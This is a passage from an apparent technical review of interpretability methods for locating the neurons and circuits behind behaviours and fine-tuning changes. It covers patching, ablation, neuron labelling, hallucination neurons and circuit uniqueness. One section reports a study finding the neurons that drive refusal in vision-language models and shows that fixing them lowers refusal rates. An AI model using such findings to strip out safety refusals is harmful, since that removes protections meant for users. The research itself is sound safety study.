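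The sets still had some connection with their tasks. On four of the six tasks, zeroing the task's own set lowered accuracy clearly more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, and far more than zeroing the sets found for other tasks. So a ranking can pick out neurons that matter for a task even when another, equally defensible ranking picks mostly different ones.

### About 100 neurons for subject–verb agreement

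An experiment by Arora and colleagues on subject–verb agreement provides the best evidence that a short list of neurons can account for a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should continue with "are" and "is". One of their four templates had only a subject, and the other three added a relative clause or a phrase such as "near the cars". They scored each neuron on 300 pairs per template, kept the highest-scoring $k$ as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

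For the test, they set every MLP neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured $m$, the score the model gave the correct verb form minus the score it gave the other. Faithfulness compares the result with that of the intact model:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m_{\text{circuit only}}-m_{\text{all averaged}}]}{\mathbb{E}[m_{\text{intact}}-m_{\text{all averaged}}]}$$

Suppose the intact model favours the correct form by 4.0, the circuit alone by 3.7, and the model with every neuron set to its average value by 1.0. Faithfulness is then $2.7/3.0=0.9$. Arora and colleagues also measured completeness by setting the circuit's neurons to their average values and leaving the other neurons unchanged. A good completeness score is close to 0, because the remaining neurons then can't do the task without the circuit.

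They report that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb. With about 200, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect. Those 200 are fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons, and the number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because they count a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions.

Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, and using its hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Hidden neurons also had the advantage over output coordinates when Arora and colleagues ranked them without using matched pairs. Relevance patching closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and the latents of sparse autoencoders, which researchers had largely turned to because they believed circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful.

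The result covers one grammatical choice in sentences built from templates. The experiment left the attention heads intact, so the circuit does not account for the whole computation. It also did not compare a base model with a fine-tuned one. Even if the same 100 neurons control a behaviour in both models, fine-tuning may have changed that behaviour through small shifts in thousands of other neurons that feed into those 100. Researchers therefore have to measure how many neurons a behaviour needs and how many account for a change in it separately.

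### Explaining a change between models

A ranking computed only in the fine-tuned model can't distinguish what fine-tuning changed from what was already there. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation should explain the change itself. It recommends that researchers first measure the change in behaviour, then run both models on the same inputs, check that another kind of fine-tuning doesn't produce the same internal difference, and test the proposed cause by intervening on it.

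They illustrate this with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Before fine-tuning, it recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 prompts describing emergencies. Fine-tuning lowered the rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). As a placebo, they trained another copy the same way on correct medical advice and found no significant change.

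Ciaperoni and colleagues then used integrated gradients to score the words of a prompt. "Headache" scored highest in the fine-tuned model, but "mild" showed the largest increase over its score in the original model. This fits a model that has begun to play down symptoms. "Mild" also showed the largest increase when they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, though the example concerns a single prompt. They say that such differences are still mainly correlational.

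They also trained a sparse autoencoder on both models. Of the 20 latents whose average activation changed most, eight had become less active. A researcher who looked only at the 20 most active latents in the fine-tuned model would have missed all eight.

Subtracting two explanations was enough to reveal "mild", so the example supports comparing models more clearly than it supports the claim in the paper's title. The proposal's main additions are the placebo and a direct test. In the direct test, copying the original model's activations into a late layer of the fine-tuned model raised the urgent-care rate by 12 points, while doing the same in an early layer had no significant effect. Both interventions replaced a whole layer's activations, so they did not trace the change to particular neurons.

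The difference between two scores can also mislead if one reads it as a change in activation. Write $g_i$ for the derivative of the behaviour score and suppose each model's score for a neuron is $m_i g_i$. The difference between the fine-tuned and base models is

$$\Delta(m_i g_i)=g_i\,\Delta m_i+m_i\,\Delta g_i+\Delta m_i\,\Delta g_i$$

with $m_i$ and $g_i$ on the right taken from the base model. If a neuron has an activation of 2 in both models but the derivative rises from 0.1 to 0.4, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The neuron did not change at all; the output became more sensitive to it. Any ranking that multiplies by $\Delta m_i$ would give this neuron a score of zero.

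### Naming what a neuron responds to

After ranking units, researchers usually try to label the top ones. Ciaperoni and colleagues read the ten prompts that activated each latent most strongly, then gave the latent a label such as "Diet and long-term risk reduction". All the prompts asked for medical advice, so the labels may not hold on other text.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron's label can fail outside the dataset it came from. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated coordinate 221 of BERT's final layer, which they call neuron 221. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates of historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would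 have had a consistent but wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences. This is partly because each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, where similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another. Hidden MLP neurons might do better than random directions because they have a privileged basis, but Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test them.

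Automatic labelling has produced descriptions of hundreds of thousands of neurons, but it has not solved this problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had generated with GPT-4. The test used 300 neurons sampled from the best-scoring 0.6%. Neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they should. One labelled "days of the week", for example, did not fire on "Thursday". The descriptions also covered only half of the cases in which neurons fired.

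The original scoring missed such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", the label would usually get a perfect score, because random passages seldom contain "2001". Huang and colleagues caught these mistakes by writing new sentences for each label. But this method can't produce a correct label where none exists, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) casts doubt on whether many neurons have a single correct description in words.

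Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. They chose tasks that depended on a concept, such as converting units, and gave the neurons labelled with that concept the activations they had on another prompt. If the neurons carried the concept, the output should have changed to match the other prompt. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did far better, but Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

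Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by ranking neurons with relevance patching, using labels only to interpret the results. They tested it on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling the neuron's activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. They did not repeat the test on the base model, so the neuron may already have had this effect before instruction tuning.

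## Testing whether a unit causes the new behaviour

Once a ranking has produced candidates, a researcher can test them by changing their activations and measuring the behaviour again. One test gives the candidates in the base model their fine-tuned activations, to see whether the behaviour appears. The other gives the candidates in the fine-tuned model their base-model activations, to see whether the behaviour disappears. The results often differ, and researchers can learn about the rest of the network from the difference.

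### Sufficiency and necessity as fractions

Let $B$ be the rate of the behaviour, such as the share of prompts that a model refuses, and let $S$ be a set of units. Write $B_{\mathrm{base}+S}$ for the rate when the base model runs with the fine-tuned activations of $S$, and $B_{\mathrm{ft}-S}$ for the rate when the fine-tuned model runs with the base activations of $S$. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}(S)=\frac{B_{\mathrm{base}+S}-B_{\mathrm{base}}}{B_{\mathrm{ft}}-B_{\mathrm{base}}},\qquad \text{necessity}(S)=\frac{B_{\mathrm{ft}}-B_{\mathrm{ft}-S}}{B_{\mathrm{ft}}-B_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

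A sufficiency of 1 means that inserting $S$ reproduces the whole change, and a necessity of 1 means that reverting $S$ removes all of it. Such scores can rise above 1 if the intervention overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the model the wrong way (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Suppose that fine-tuning raises the rate of the new behaviour from 10% to 60%. Inserting $S$ into the base model raises the rate to 35%, and reverting $S$ in the fine-tuned model lowers it to 50%. Sufficiency is $(35-10)/50$, or 50%, and necessity is $(60-50)/50$, or 20%. Researchers could truthfully report either that $S$ can produce half of the change or that removing $S$ undoes only a fifth of it.

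Redundancy would explain the gap. When $S$ is reverted, everything else that fine-tuning changed is still in place, and it keeps the rate at 50%, which is 80% of the total change. $S$ can produce 50% of the change by itself. These add up to 130%, so about 30% of the change would happen with either $S$ or the rest, and that 30% is exactly the gap between sufficiency and necessity. (This treats reverting $S$ as equivalent to inserting everything else, which is only roughly true, since other units may respond when $S$ changes.)

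Joint dependence has the opposite effect. If inserting $S$ gave only 20% and reverting it left 35%, sufficiency would be 20% and necessity 50%. The rest of the network could then produce 50% of the change without $S$, $S$ could produce 20% without the rest, and the remaining 30% would need both.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the two extremes as logic gates. If a behaviour appears when either of two units has changed (an OR gate), inserting one change is enough to produce it, but reverting one doesn't remove it. If the behaviour needs both changes (an AND gate), reverting one removes it, but inserting one doesn't produce it. Running only one of the tests misses units in one of these arrangements, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of what post-training does to such circuits, combines both tests.

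The fractions also depend on the scale. Converting the same four rates to log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, gives a sufficiency of 61% and a necessity of 16%. With 100 separate prompts per condition, the drop from 60% to 50% would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the true necessity could easily be zero. Running every condition on the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise.

### Copying activations between models

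Activation patching usually copies activations within one model, from a run on one input to a run on another. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) copies attention head activations between two models given the same input, and introduces the name "cross-model activation patching" for this method. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does the same with whole layers, and measures how each swap changes the gap in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected response.

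For neurons, the researcher runs both models on the prompt and records the activations of $S$ in one of them (the donor). The other model (the receiver) then generates the next token with those values in place of its own. If the test covers a whole response, the donor must also process each new token so that the copied activations come from the same text the receiver is generating.

Even when $S$ has high sufficiency, the change may have begun in earlier layers, because a unit can matter for what it passes on, as Sun and colleagues found. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". If the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring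 "Prize" back, even though the head still has the wrong input. The opposite test, which puts activations from the random words into the correct prompt, shows that the head and both words are also necessary.

The researcher also has to choose which token positions to patch. In the Nobel example, patching the neuron at "Nobel" would have no effect, because the neuron affects the output at "Peace". For refusal, many studies patch only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. This can miss information that reaches later tokens directly from earlier parts of the prompt. Patching only the response can also mislead, because once the model has written "I cannot", that text makes a refusal likely whatever happens to $S$ afterwards. A fair test of necessity usually reverts $S$ at every position, then narrows the range to find out where $S$ matters.

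### Zero, mean and resample ablation

In many studies, researchers have or test only the fine-tuned model, so they need another source for the replacement activation. They can set the neuron's activation to zero (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation) or its value on a different input (resample ablation).

Setting a neuron to zero may give it a value it never normally takes. If its activation is between 3 and 5 on all ordinary text, the later layers have never received a zero from it, and the model may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Zero also doesn't necessarily switch a neuron off. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen et al., 2025) reports a mean activation of −0.26 and a 75th percentile of −0.05 in Llama 3.1 on English Wikipedia. Setting a neuron with these values to zero would usually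 raise its activation.

Mondal and colleagues argue that setting neurons to a low percentile deactivates them better than setting them to zero, because it did more damage in their question-answering tests, but their results are mixed. In one version of Mistral Nemo's Vietnamese test, setting the neurons to zero left the share of exactly correct answers at 39%, while setting them to their 10th percentile cut it to 0%. But in a Hindi test of Llama 3.1, setting them to zero cut the share from 38% to 23%, while setting them to their 10th percentile cut it only to 37%.

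An average is typical for each neuron, but the averages of many neurons together may form a combination that no input produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites Chan and colleagues, who raised this objection to both zero and mean ablation. Resampling uses values from a real input, and the choice of input determines what the test can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, replacing activations from "The Colosseum is in" with those from "The Louvre is in" shows which units carry the landmark, while using an Italian version of the prompt shows which carry the language. Neither replacement would reveal a unit that responds the same way to the original prompt and its replacement. Zeroing and resampling can also give conflicting results for the same neurons, as they did in Arora and colleagues' experiment on state capitals.

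None of the three isolates what fine-tuning changed. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 in the base model and 2.5 in the fine-tuned one, zeroing it removes all 2.5, most of which was there before fine-tuning, while reverting it removes only the extra 0.5. A behaviour could therefore collapse when the neuron is zeroed but hardly change when it is reverted. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives a similar mismatch for two inputs to one idealised model. In that model, the effect of patching a unit is proportional to the difference between its activations on the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it is proportional to its existing activation, and neither quantity limits the other.

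Cross-model patching avoids this confusion, but it can also produce unusual activations. If fine-tuning has raised a neuron's activation from 1 to 20, inserting 20 into the base model may push it as far outside its normal range as zeroing the neuron would.

### Self-repair

A model can partly make up for the loss of a component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the best-known case, in which a model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. If a researcher ablates one of these heads, a backup head that normally contributes little copies the name instead.

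This is called self-repair, and it makes components look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues that the compensation was about 70% of the original effect. At that rate, ablating a component that adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only about 0.6. The component's effect would still be visible, but the measurement would understate it by a factor of more than three.

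Self-repair lowers a unit's necessity in the same way as redundancy. Redundant units are all active in the intact model, so comparing activations can find them, but a backup may not look unusual until something else has failed. Finding backups therefore requires ablating the known units and searching again.

### Controls in a search for safety neurons

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, combined several of these precautions. They studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, looking for neurons that cause the models to refuse harmful requests. They use "neuron" more broadly than most studies do, counting the two factors of a gated activation separately and including coordinates of the attention output, so their totals aren't directly comparable with counts of MLP neurons.

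The study first trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts the model had refused from harmless ones it had answered. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidate units per model, of which it tested the top 500. For each unit, it replaced the activation with the unit's average on harmless prompts and measured the average drop, across 250 harmful prompts, in the probability that the response would open like a refusal.

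A small drop proves little, since changing almost any neuron shifts the output slightly. Li and colleagues therefore did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. They scored each candidate by

$$Z_n=\frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n-\mu_{\mathrm{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ctrl}}}$$

where $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the candidate's average drop, and $\mu_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' drops. They converted these scores to p-values by assuming a normal distribution. If the controls' effects have a long upper tail, those p-values will be too small.

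Testing 500 neurons at the usual 5% level would accept about 25 by chance even if none had a special effect. To prevent this, Li and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the neurons accepted. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/500$, and accepts the first $k$ neurons. For 76 neurons to pass, for example, the 76th p-value must be no more than 0.0076.

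Li and colleagues then fixed all the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice, with new probes and controls. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the final set. Li and colleagues interpret the neurons found later as backups, but some may have ranked below the top 500 in the first round and been tested only once the confirmed neurons were removed.

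The final sets had 48 to 130 neurons, with an average of 88. Fixing every neuron in a set at its average value on harmless prompts lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out prompts from the original datasets, and by 2 to 21 points on prompts from a different dataset. In a larger test of harmful requests, most of them accompanied by an image, the refusal rate fell by 8 to 87 points, with an average of 43.

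The same search on harmful images, each paired with a neutral question, found at most nine neurons in any model. Fixing those neurons lowered refusal on similar images by up to 40 points but had little consistent effect on new ones. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal of harmful text depends on a small set of neurons and that refusal of harmful images is more spread out. They found no image neurons in two models, but one of these had refused only 5.7% of the images to begin with, so there was little refusal to trace.

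Any such test must also measure the model's other abilities, because a model that produces nonsense also stops refusing. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed 500 directions from the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Refusals fell by 27 points, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1,083%. They attribute the drop in refusals to general damage to the model rather than the loss of anything specific to safety. Fixing the safety neurons did much less damage. Perplexity changed by at most 7.4%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models tested on it.

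The measure of the behaviour also needs checking. On the prompts from the different dataset, fixing Gemma-4-31B's safety neurons lowered refusals by 23.5 points when Li and colleagues counted stock phrases such as "I cannot", but by only 2 points when another language model judged whether each response had complied. In that test, the neurons mostly affected how Gemma worded a refusal. The two measures agreed much better in other models.

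Li and colleagues compared candidate neurons with random neurons one at a time, but they did not fix 88 random neurons together and measure refusal. The joint test needs that control because effects too small to notice in single neurons can add up. They also studied only finished models, so their results don't show what safety training changed.

### Where a behaviour is computed and where to change it

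If editing or retraining certain units changes a behaviour, this may not be good evidence that the behaviour is located in them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. Layers that restored more of it presumably carry more of the fact.

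Next, they replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the second weight matrix of one MLP block. They tried nine layers, expecting edits to work best where tracing had found the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, where ROME is usually applied in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there.

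Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for the tracing results to explain. However, they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average across methods and goals, but the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points.

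Hase and colleagues themselves reply that where a behaviour is computed and where it is easiest to change are different questions. They still think causal tracing reveals where a model carries information about a fact. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream, so many layers could store a fact even if only some do.

If retraining a set of neurons produces a behaviour, that shows they can produce it, but the original fine-tuning may have worked through other neurons. Even neurons that pass both cross-model tests may be poor targets for removing the behaviour, because further training could bring it back through other parts of the model.

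Mondal and colleagues found that training neurons linked to particular languages worked almost no better than training random ones. They selected neurons that fired mainly on text in one language, then trained Llama 3.1 in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Among the MLP neurons, they updated only those selected for English, the test language, or both. Accuracy was 80.1% to 80.3% in Vietnamese, 74.9% in Hindi and 69.8% to 70.0% in Urdu, compared with 80.1%, 74.8% and 69.8% when they trained random neurons instead.

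This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attention layers and the final classifier were also trained in every version, and changes to them may account for nearly all the learning. The random control was also only loosely matched to the language neurons, since it used ten neurons from every layer, while one of the two selection methods had found language neurons mostly in the later layers. Setting language neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text, so they may still help it process a language even though training them didn't help with this task.

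## Whether other neurons would have done as well

A set of neurons is unique if no other, non-overlapping set would produce the same effect. Researchers seldom test this. They usually change the activations of the neurons they found, do the same to an equal number of random neurons, and report that only the first change affected the behaviour. This shows that the effect depends on which neurons are changed, not just how many. It doesn't rule out another set that would work as well, because a random draw will almost never find one.

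Suppose that ten separate sets of ten neurons in Gemma 3 4B could each produce a behaviour, and a researcher has found one of them. The other nine sets contain 90 of the model's nearly 350,000 neurons, so only about one in 400 random draws of ten neurons would include even one of those 90. A control that uses random draws would therefore show no effect almost every time, even though the researcher could just as well have reported any of the other nine sets.

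Even perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity don't show that a neuron is unique. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 drives a neuron in layer 20, which produces the new behaviour. Giving either neuron its fine-tuned activation in the base model makes the behaviour appear, and returning either one to its base activation in the fine-tuned model removes it. Both neurons therefore score 1 on both tests.

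### The claim about hallucination neurons

The best-documented dispute over uniqueness concerns neurons linked to false answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for them in six open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They put trivia questions to each model ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they compared the length of the vector it wrote with the length of the MLP block's whole output:

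$$\frac{|m_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert}{\lVert\sum_j m_j v_j\rVert}$$

Gao and colleagues averaged this ratio over the tokens of the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". They then trained a sparse probe to pick out the false answers, and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model. Gemma 3 4B had about 35.

A probe trained on Gemma's 35 H-neurons correctly judged whether an answer was false 77% of the time on new trivia questions, half of which had been answered falsely. A probe trained on 35 random neurons was right 62% of the time. The H-neurons were clearly better, but the random neurons still beat guessing by 12 points, so information about whether an answer is false must spread well beyond the H-neurons.

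Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect behaviour by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured four behaviours they call over-compliance: accepting a false premise, adopting misleading text from the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and following harmful instructions. Larger factors generally made all four more common, with some reversals.

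Gao and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons for this experiment, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network in general. None of the four measures shows whether suppressing the neurons makes a model's trivia answers more accurate. Gao and colleagues had tuned the probe's L1 penalty partly to preserve trivia performance when they suppressed the selected neurons.

They also claim that H-neurons arise in pre-training, which would mean that fine-tuned models inherit them. They applied each probe, unchanged, to the base version of the same model. In all six models and on three sets of questions, the probe ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance. The H-neurons' weights also generally changed less than other neurons' weights between the base and instruction-tuned versions.

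This is good evidence that the signal exists before instruction tuning, but weaker evidence about the particular neurons. The base-model test compared the probes with chance, and random neurons also carry some of the signal. The measure of weight change covered $w_i$ and $v_i$ but left out $k_i$, which also determines when a gated neuron fires. Gao and colleagues also did not scale the neurons in the base models, so the neurons may predict false answers there without affecting behaviour.

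### Two re-tests

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random false answer above a random true one. Gemma's probes scored 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, where guessing would score 0.5 on each, so detection still worked, though only modestly on NQ-Open.

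Cavus and colleagues examined how often the L1 penalty had dropped neurons that carried much the same information as the selected ones. They looked for unselected neurons whose activations correlated with those of the selected neurons, and refitted the probe on five resampled versions of the training data. They also tried an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons instead of selecting among them, and checked how many of the original neurons still ranked at the top.

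| Questions | Neurons selected | With an unselected correlate above 0.7 | Average Jaccard similarity between refits | Still at the top with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close correlate that the probe had left out. At a Jaccard similarity of 0.45, about 38% of a fixed-length list changes when the same data are resampled. The correlation count would be more informative if compared with the same count for random neurons, since close correlates may be common throughout the network.

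The probes' performance on other datasets gives more direct evidence. The neurons selected for BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, yet probes using either set detected the same false answers in BioASQ well above chance. The NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 and BioASQ's own probe scored 0.969. The selection was not arbitrary, though, because TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, when chance would give almost none. One of the four (neuron 4146 in layer 16) also appeared in MedGemma's BioASQ list.

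One could test whether the close correlates also affect the answers by suppressing them instead of the selected neurons and comparing the effects. Cavus and colleagues propose this control but did not run it. They did compare the selected neurons with random ones from the same layers, using 500 questions and five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons set to zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
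|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect that suppressing random neurons does not. However, they tested significance only against the unchanged model. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and suppressing the selected ones lowered it by 2.4, a difference of five answers in 500. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy more than suppressing the selected ones did, though in the opposite direction. These results therefore don't establish an effect specific to the selected neurons.

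The direction of the effect also fits poorly with the original claim. If these neurons produced false answers, setting them to zero should have made the models more accurate, but both models became slightly less accurate.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran a broader causal test and found no statistically significant effect on the rate of wrong answers. They selected neurons separately for six kinds of task, then scaled their activations in three models on 200 new questions per task. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but can't be used to control it. They add that over-compliance, which Gao and colleagues measured, may respond differently.

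Their lists were no more stable than those of Cavus and colleagues. Refitting a probe with a different random seed gave an average Jaccard similarity of 0.47. The probes also did badly outside their own task, with an average AUROC of 0.563 compared with 0.783 within it. That comparison uses "hallucination" loosely, since the tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting insecure code, and every wrong answer counted. Probes scored 0.626 to 0.868 when transferred between the three question-answering datasets that Cavus and colleagues used.

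### Every subset of 12 neurons

Correlations can only suggest which other neurons might have the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for alternatives by intervention. It follows up an essay by Goodfire, an interpretability company, about a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Removing a group of 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

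In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz measured the margin between the score of the right answer and that of the wrong one, and selected 12 neurons mainly by how much zeroing them reduced it. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up to almost exactly the effect of zeroing all 12. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%.

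When Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. Each neuron had nearly the same activation on every question, so zeroing it had removed a constant that the model relies on. Nothing suggested that the neurons carried information about a particular country. The zeroing results are therefore weaker evidence than they would normally be that the group helps the model recall capitals. Fine-tuning could make a neuron of this kind newly active, and the neuron would pass a comparison with random neurons if the model had come to depend on it.

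The second experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model was asked only for the main character. This was meant to make the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). It worked in 28 of 32 cases across three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B), and random neurons never had the same effect.

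The whole group was rarely needed to change the preferred answer. The smallest subset that changed it had a median size of four neurons in Qwen and two in the other models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

The number of non-overlapping alternatives depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 1.5, any two neurons are enough to change the answer, and the 12 can be divided into six separate pairs. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven drawn from the 12 must overlap. The neurons are equally interchangeable in both cases, but only the first case has non-overlapping alternatives.

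Yavuz's data fit this pattern. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This finding is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and because the models differed in their typical margins.

The study has a single author and covers only base models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. It measured the non-overlapping subsets by their effect on the margin, without checking what the models then wrote. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin, so the intervention worked partly by disrupting the right answer. The search was exhaustive only within each group of 12, so in the 11 cases where it found no alternative, neurons outside the group might still have provided one.

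### Several circuits for one behaviour

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with 536 different interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

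When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by this method rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number fell, but many explanations remained. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

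Six hidden neurons can't form 85 separate circuits, so most of these circuits must overlap. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits with little overlap in GPT-2, an old but real language model. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. After finding one circuit for a task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

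They mainly used sentences like the one about John and Mary, which the model should complete with "Mary". Two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, ranked the right name higher every time. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. Over 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues argue that these alternatives are active in the intact model, unlike the backup heads involved in self-repair. Their evidence is incomplete because their method learns which of about 32,500 connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. The resulting circuit could work on its own even if the intact model hardly relies on it.

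Chen and colleagues' results also contain something close to a shared core of three connections, which alone gave 86.7% accuracy. Cutting any one of them from the intact model made almost no difference, but cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. When they excluded all three, they found a good circuit for each of the task's two sentence patterns but not for the whole task.

### How the search settings affect the answer

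Whether a behaviour looks localised can depend on how many units the search keeps. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, studied why code-writing models tend to default to Python. They ranked attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not single neurons, by the effect of ablating them. They then kept the top 12 or top 40 and searched within those for a smaller set that had at least 90% of the combined effect.

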